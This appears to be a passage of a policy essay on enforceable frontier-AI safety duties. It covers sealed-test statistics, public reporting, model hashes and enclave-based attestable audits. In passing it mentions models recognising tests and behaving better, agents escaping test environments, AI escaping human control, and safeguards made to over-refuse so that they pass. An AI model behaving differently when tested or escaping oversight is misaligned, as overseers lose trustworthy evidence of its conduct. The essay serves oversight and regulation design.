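An outcome goal gives the company a reason to improve its score, and it may do so without improving the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel vehicles. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI, citing research showing that one frontier developer tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. Models can also learn the test questions during training, sometimes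 by accident. The paper cites another study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

A company can game a management duty by writing the plan and doing little else, and the Nimrod safety case shows how convincing the result can look. In the working paper that preceded their article, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) describe this approach as moving discretion from the regulator to the company. They later concluded that it entangles government and companies far more than other kinds of regulation do, because regulators need to intervene at several stages of production and it is unclear what counts as "good management". Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought the results were unlikely to be reliable enough to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. AI may turn out differently,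 but most current duties in the field are of this kind, so these conclusions are a warning.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, separates the question of how specific a requirement should be from the question of who should specify it. This helps answer the common objection that any number in a law will soon be out of date. A legislature could set the principle and the penalty in law, and let an expert agency choose the number and revise it every year.

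The three kinds of duty also work well together. For risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as a model escaping human control, a management duty may be the best available. Where a reasonable test exists, a regulator can require an outcome and add a few fixed rules about evidence, such as who holds the test questions and which version of the model must be tested.

The regulator has to publish whatever standard it chooses. Otherwise outsiders cannot check whether developers comply, and developers can hardly be blamed for failing to. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that in 2026 the US government turned a voluntary testing programme into what was effectively a licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, could state what a developer had to do to get approval. In September, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly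 revealed* that almost nobody knew what was in the government's framework for judging releases, although the government had just handed over 132 pages of records.

### A duty with a number in it

Suppose a law contained this sentence: "A developer may not release a model above the capability threshold unless its safeguard fails on less than 1 per cent of a sealed test set." No legislature has passed such a law, and the 1 per cent figure is only an illustration. A sealed test set is a collection of harmful requests that an outside organisation keeps secret from the developer.

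The sentence does not specify which statistic must meet the threshold. If the test has 300 requests and the safeguard fails on two, the observed failure rate is 2 ÷ 300, or 0.67 per cent, so the developer can claim to have passed. However, the 300 requests are only a sample, and another 300 might have produced four failures or none.

A more cautious regulator would consider the highest plausible failure rate, using the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. If the true failure rate were at this bound, a result this good or better would occur only 5 per cent of the time. For two failures in 300 trials, the bound is about 2.1 per cent, more than twice the limit.

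With no failures, the calculation is short. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that 300 independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The upper bound is therefore just under 1 per cent. A test with no failures needs at least 299 trials to bring the bound below 1 per cent, so 300 is only one more than the minimum.

The choice of statistic makes a large difference to which safeguards pass a 300-request test:

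| True failure rate | Chance of passing if the observed rate must be under 1 per cent (up to two failures) | Chance of passing if the upper bound must be under 1 per cent (no failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 99.6 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 81 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 42 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

The upper bound protects the public much better, but about a quarter of the time it would reject a good safeguard that fails only once in a thousand requests. With a larger test of 628 requests and up to two failures, the upper bound is still below 1 per cent, and the same safeguard would pass about 97 per cent of the time. The developer would have to choose the larger test in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding requests until it passed.

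### The details a duty must settle

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose that the 300 requests are 30 requests, each worded in ten slightly different ways, and that the safeguard always treats all ten versions alike. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score gives an upper bound of about 9.5 per cent. This is a realistic worry, since nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one task. The duty must therefore specify what to sample from and how to draw the sample.

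It must also define a trial. A malicious user whose request fails will try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A trial should therefore allow a set number of attempts at the same goal.

Repeat tests create another gap, because a developer can take several and report only the best. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 300-request test. Over ten such tests, the chance of passing at least one rises to about 40 per cent. Chatbot Arena's 27 variants are an example of this selective reporting.

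The deadline matters because a test run too early may cover an old version of the model, while a report published on release day leaves nobody time to object. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers share models with a standards body for review up to 30 days before release, according to Marcus in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews and later require models to pass before release in the United States.

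The duty should name one responsible officer, for the reason Pavlock and McCandless gave when they insisted that "directing minds" answer in person. It should also list every exception. If xAI had listed its exceptions, everyone could have seen whether its limit on dishonesty exempted coding models.

With these gaps closed, the illustrative duty is much longer:

The following duty is an illustration, not an existing law. It covers any model that solves at least half of the hacking tasks in the regulator's current test, or that its developer has not shown to solve fewer. It applies whenever the developer gives anyone outside the company access to the model or widens that access. After the developer has finalized the version for release, an independent test-holder draws 300 requests at random from a sealed pool. Each request has a different goal, and the tester may reword it up to ten times.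 The developer may go ahead only if no request gets substantial help from the model, as judged by graders the test-holder chooses. After a failed test, the next one uses 600 new requests, and each later test uses twice as many as the one before. The test takes place no more than 30 days before release, and the developer publishes its report at least ten days before release. The chief executive signs the decision and may not delegate it. The developer may install an urgent fix for a security flaw without a new test, but it must tell the regulator within 24 hours and complete the test within 14 days. The developer breaches the duty if it releases the model without a passing test, releases a different version, or publishes a late or false report. It must then withdraw access until it complies, and pay a fixed share of revenue for each day of the breach.

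Clause 5 removes most of the benefit of trying again. However many times it is retested, a safeguard that fails on 1 per cent of requests has only about a 5 per cent chance of ever passing, because it is very unlikely to get through 600 or 1,200 requests without a failure. Clause 1 puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a company cannot do what OpenAI did with long-range autonomy and treat an ability as absent when it has no reliable test for it.

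A developer could still game this duty by training a safeguard to refuse anything that mentions computer security. That safeguard would pass the test but annoy legitimate customers, so the regulator would also need to monitor the rate of wrongful refusals. The developer might also cultivate a friendly test-holder, which is a reason for the state to assign one. The duty doesn't address agents escaping from a test environment, because a filter against malicious customers doesn't prevent that. Internal use needs a separate duty with a different measure, such as whether outside experts can break out of the environment.

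The sealed pool would also be expensive to maintain. Five developers each testing four models a year would need at least 6,000 requests, not counting repeat tests. If developers saw the requests during a test, the test-holder would have to replace all of them afterwards.

### The matching public report

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts, is a useful comparison for the public report. It covers tests of what a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. On each of its 28 criteria, a developer earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and a whole point for meeting a fuller one. Only information in the report itself counts toward the score.

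The table gives the entries that an imaginary developer might publish under the illustrative duty, with the closest STREAM requirement beside each.

| Field | Entry in the imaginary report | Closest STREAM requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "On 27 May the chief executive approved the release of M-7 to paying customers on 10 June. Free users will not have access." | None |
| Model version | "Identity codes for the weights, the filter, the standing instructions and the serving software" (with the four codes) | The exact version tested and the safeguards active during the test |
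| Claim | "The safeguard fails on under 1 per cent of requests like those in the pool." | An overall conclusion about capability or risk, connected to the evidence |
| Evidence | "20 May: no failures in 600 requests. 2 May: four failures in 300, with an earlier filter." | The number of questions, the scoring method, the results and their uncertainty |
| Dissent | "Two of nine safety advisers wanted to wait, because the pool has few long tasks. The chief executive judged that our limit on session length was enough." | Notable disagreements about how to interpret the results |
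| Redactions and reasons | "Twelve sample requests, because they describe working attacks. The reviewer has read them." | A statement from an independent party that has seen the withheld details |
| Reviewer's conclusion | "The results support the claim for short requests. We saw no evidence about long tasks." | None, apart from statements about withheld details |
| Triggers for reversal | "We will suspend access within 24 hours if anyone shows a method that gets more than five of 100 sealed requests through." | Conditions that would show the conclusion to be false |

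Each entry lets somebody contradict the developer. The test-holder knows how many tests took place, so the developer cannot hide the failure on 2 May. The two advisers can object if the report misstates their view, provided the law protects them for doing so. The reviewer should write their own conclusion, and the developer should have no power to edit it. Outside researchers can look for a method that meets the trigger, and if they find one, everyone can see whether the developer suspends access within a day.

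A company can easily leave the dissent field empty. If the report records only the final decision, readers will not see the most informative disagreement about it. The developer should therefore state how many people it asked, even if all of them agreed.

STREAM calls for more detail than the imaginary report gives about how a developer runs and interprets its tests. Under STREAM, the developer should provide a sample question, describe how it got the best performance out of the model and compare the results with those of human experts. It should also state whether it decided before or after the test which scores would be reassuring. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability. Regulators could reasonably require this for the capability test in clause 1.

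But McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to judge reports, so it doesn't assess who approved a release or whether the model is safe. They point out that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. A law that required only a good STREAM score would produce clearer reports but wouldn't limit what developers could release.

Even developers' reporting was incomplete. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, full details of how testers had prompted the model, or concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

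Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how much an omission can matter. OpenAI's o3 scored 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1, but OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 did better than o1, scoring 44 per cent against 35 per cent. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest.

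The three reports date from spring 2025, before McCaslin and colleagues published the standard, so current reports may be better. The study is still encouraging because most of the criteria were within reach of at least one company, which makes it hard for the others to argue that compliance would be impractical.

### Proving that customers get the tested model

None of this helps if the developer sells a different model from the one it tested. The identity codes in the imaginary report address this problem. Each is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Publishing the hash therefore commits the developer to one exact file without revealing its contents.

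Customers cannot check a published hash themselves, because they cannot see the file on the developer's servers. The developer could publish the hash of the tested model and run something else. Somebody has to compare the published hash with that of the running model, and the easiest solution is to give an auditor enough access to do it.

Tang proposes a way for more people to take part, modelled on operating systems, whose makers can publish a hash for each component. By contrast, the "Model 4.5" that people use today may differ from the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow. Tang has three steps:

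1. The developer includes a hash in the name of every version it deploys. It also runs the model so that the same input always produces the same output, which lets someone with the file replay a test.
2. The developer runs the tests for the system card inside secure hardware, which creates a complete record that nobody can alter afterwards.
3. The developer deposits the exact model with a third party and commits in advance to a date or condition for releasing it. Anyone can then check the hash and replay the record.

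The last step would give outsiders a check that no longer depends on trusting an auditor, but it would come late. It should still discourage cheating, because a developer would know that the public would eventually find out. Tang's example of a condition, that public models already "dominate on all tracked risks", is too vague for a legal duty because the developer could argue for years about whether it had been met. A regulator would need to name the tests and the body that decides. Some models may also remain dangerous or commercially valuable for longer than expected, which would put pressure on that body to delay.

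Developers would also need a rule for small changes. They adjust filters and instructions constantly, and each change produces a new hash. Separate hashes for the weights, filter, instructions and software would show which part had changed. The duty could then require a new test for a change to the weights or the filter, but only a new hash for a correction to a welcome message.

### Secure hardware and attestable audits

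The secure hardware in Tang's second step is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes it as an isolated environment that encrypts data before storing them in memory. Even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read what is inside. Trask and colleagues explain how an outsider can learn what an enclave is running:

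1. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records its hash.
2. The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key that depends on numbers the manufacturer built into it. This signed list is the attestation. It includes a random number from the outsider, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The outsider compares the hashes with those of the software that should be running, and sends data only if all of them match.

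The comparison depends on reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. Without them, an outsider could tell that the software had not changed but not what it did. Not everyone has to check, because one honest person who finds a mismatch can expose it.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these tools to connect a test with the model that people later use. The auditor sends the test to an enclave and the developer sends the model, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. This statement goes into a public log. When the developer offers the model to customers, it loads the model into another enclave, which checks the model's hash against the log and stops if it doesn't match. Each answer a customer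 receives comes with a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

This is the proof that the illustrative duty requires. If the hash covered filters as well as weights, the imaginary developer that removed its filter before launch could not have obtained a matching statement. Google could also have used such a system to settle which model Deep Think was running on.

The prototype was far from practical. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. Generating 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. Their system can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but the two may behave differently, so a test of one is weaker evidence about the other.

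The hardware has since improved a great deal. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, reports a pilot that ran a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a GPU enclave. MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, supplied secret prompts for one test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute did so for another. The evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that an earlier trial, run in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, had used only public material.

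A test-holder could use the same arrangement to keep a pool of requests secret through many tests, which would greatly reduce the cost of replacing them. Each side may also need to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues let hidden code call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The pilot used Flash Lite, a lightweight model, and running the largest models this way would be harder. The enclave shuts down after the test, so a developer would need a further step, such as the one Schnabl and colleagues designed, to prove that customers get the same model. Enclave security also assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. Google owned both the cloud and the model in this pilot, so evaluators who distrusted Google would have been better off with another company's cloud, though Google might then have worried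 about the security of its weights.

### Costs and weaknesses

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential computing slowed a well-configured system by about 1 to 3 per cent when it answered requests on recent Nvidia chips. The slowdown was 30 to 40 per cent for standard software with poor settings, and 10 to 13 per cent for training. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be welcome. They used one machine with eight GPUs, did not measure the time needed for attestation, and did not test whether the protection worked.

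The security company Trail of Bits audited a private AI system that Meta had built for WhatsApp. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker use fake devices to read users' messages from protected memory, while the attestation still appeared valid. Meta fixed the flaw, but only after experts had looked for it. An attestation is therefore only as reliable as the software it covers, and a regulator that relies on one should pay for regular attempts to break it.

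With zero-knowledge proofs, outsiders would not have to trust the hardware. The developer commits to a model by publishing its hash, then produces a mathematical proof that this model gave a particular answer. Anyone can verify the proof without seeing the weights. Tang suggests using such proofs until the developer releases the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, so a developer could not realistically attach one to every answer. It might be able to spot-check a few answers, particularly from smaller models.

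| Method | What it can show | Whom outsiders must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The developer committed to one exact file | Whoever compares it with the model in use | Ready now, at almost no cost |
| Reproducible build | The software in use comes from known source code | At least one honest person who rebuilds it | Common for some software, but the source must be available |
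| Attestation | A particular model and software ran in a genuine enclave | The chip maker, and the experts who looked for flaws | Small slowdown; one pilot with a proprietary model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave a particular answer | The mathematics and the proof software | Too slow for routine use with large models |

A regulator could immediately require developers to publish hashes and have auditors compare them with the models in use. Auditors with at least AAL-2 access should be doing this anyway. Attested tests for the sealed requests could follow. Requiring every developer to serve every customer from an enclave would be premature, since nobody has publicly shown that this works for the largest models.

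### What the proofs leave open

Even perfect proof that a test took place does not show that the test was good. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to systems of several agents. If the sealed pool contains only short requests, an enclave will correctly certify a result that is little evidence of how an agent behaves when it works for three days.

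A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Attestation proves that customers get the same weights that were tested, but those weights can still behave differently in real use. Random checks on real use, with protection for customers' privacy, would provide better evidence of that behaviour than a stronger signature.

Attestation also cannot reveal a model that the developer never puts in an enclave. An auditor would still have to search the company for models like the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.
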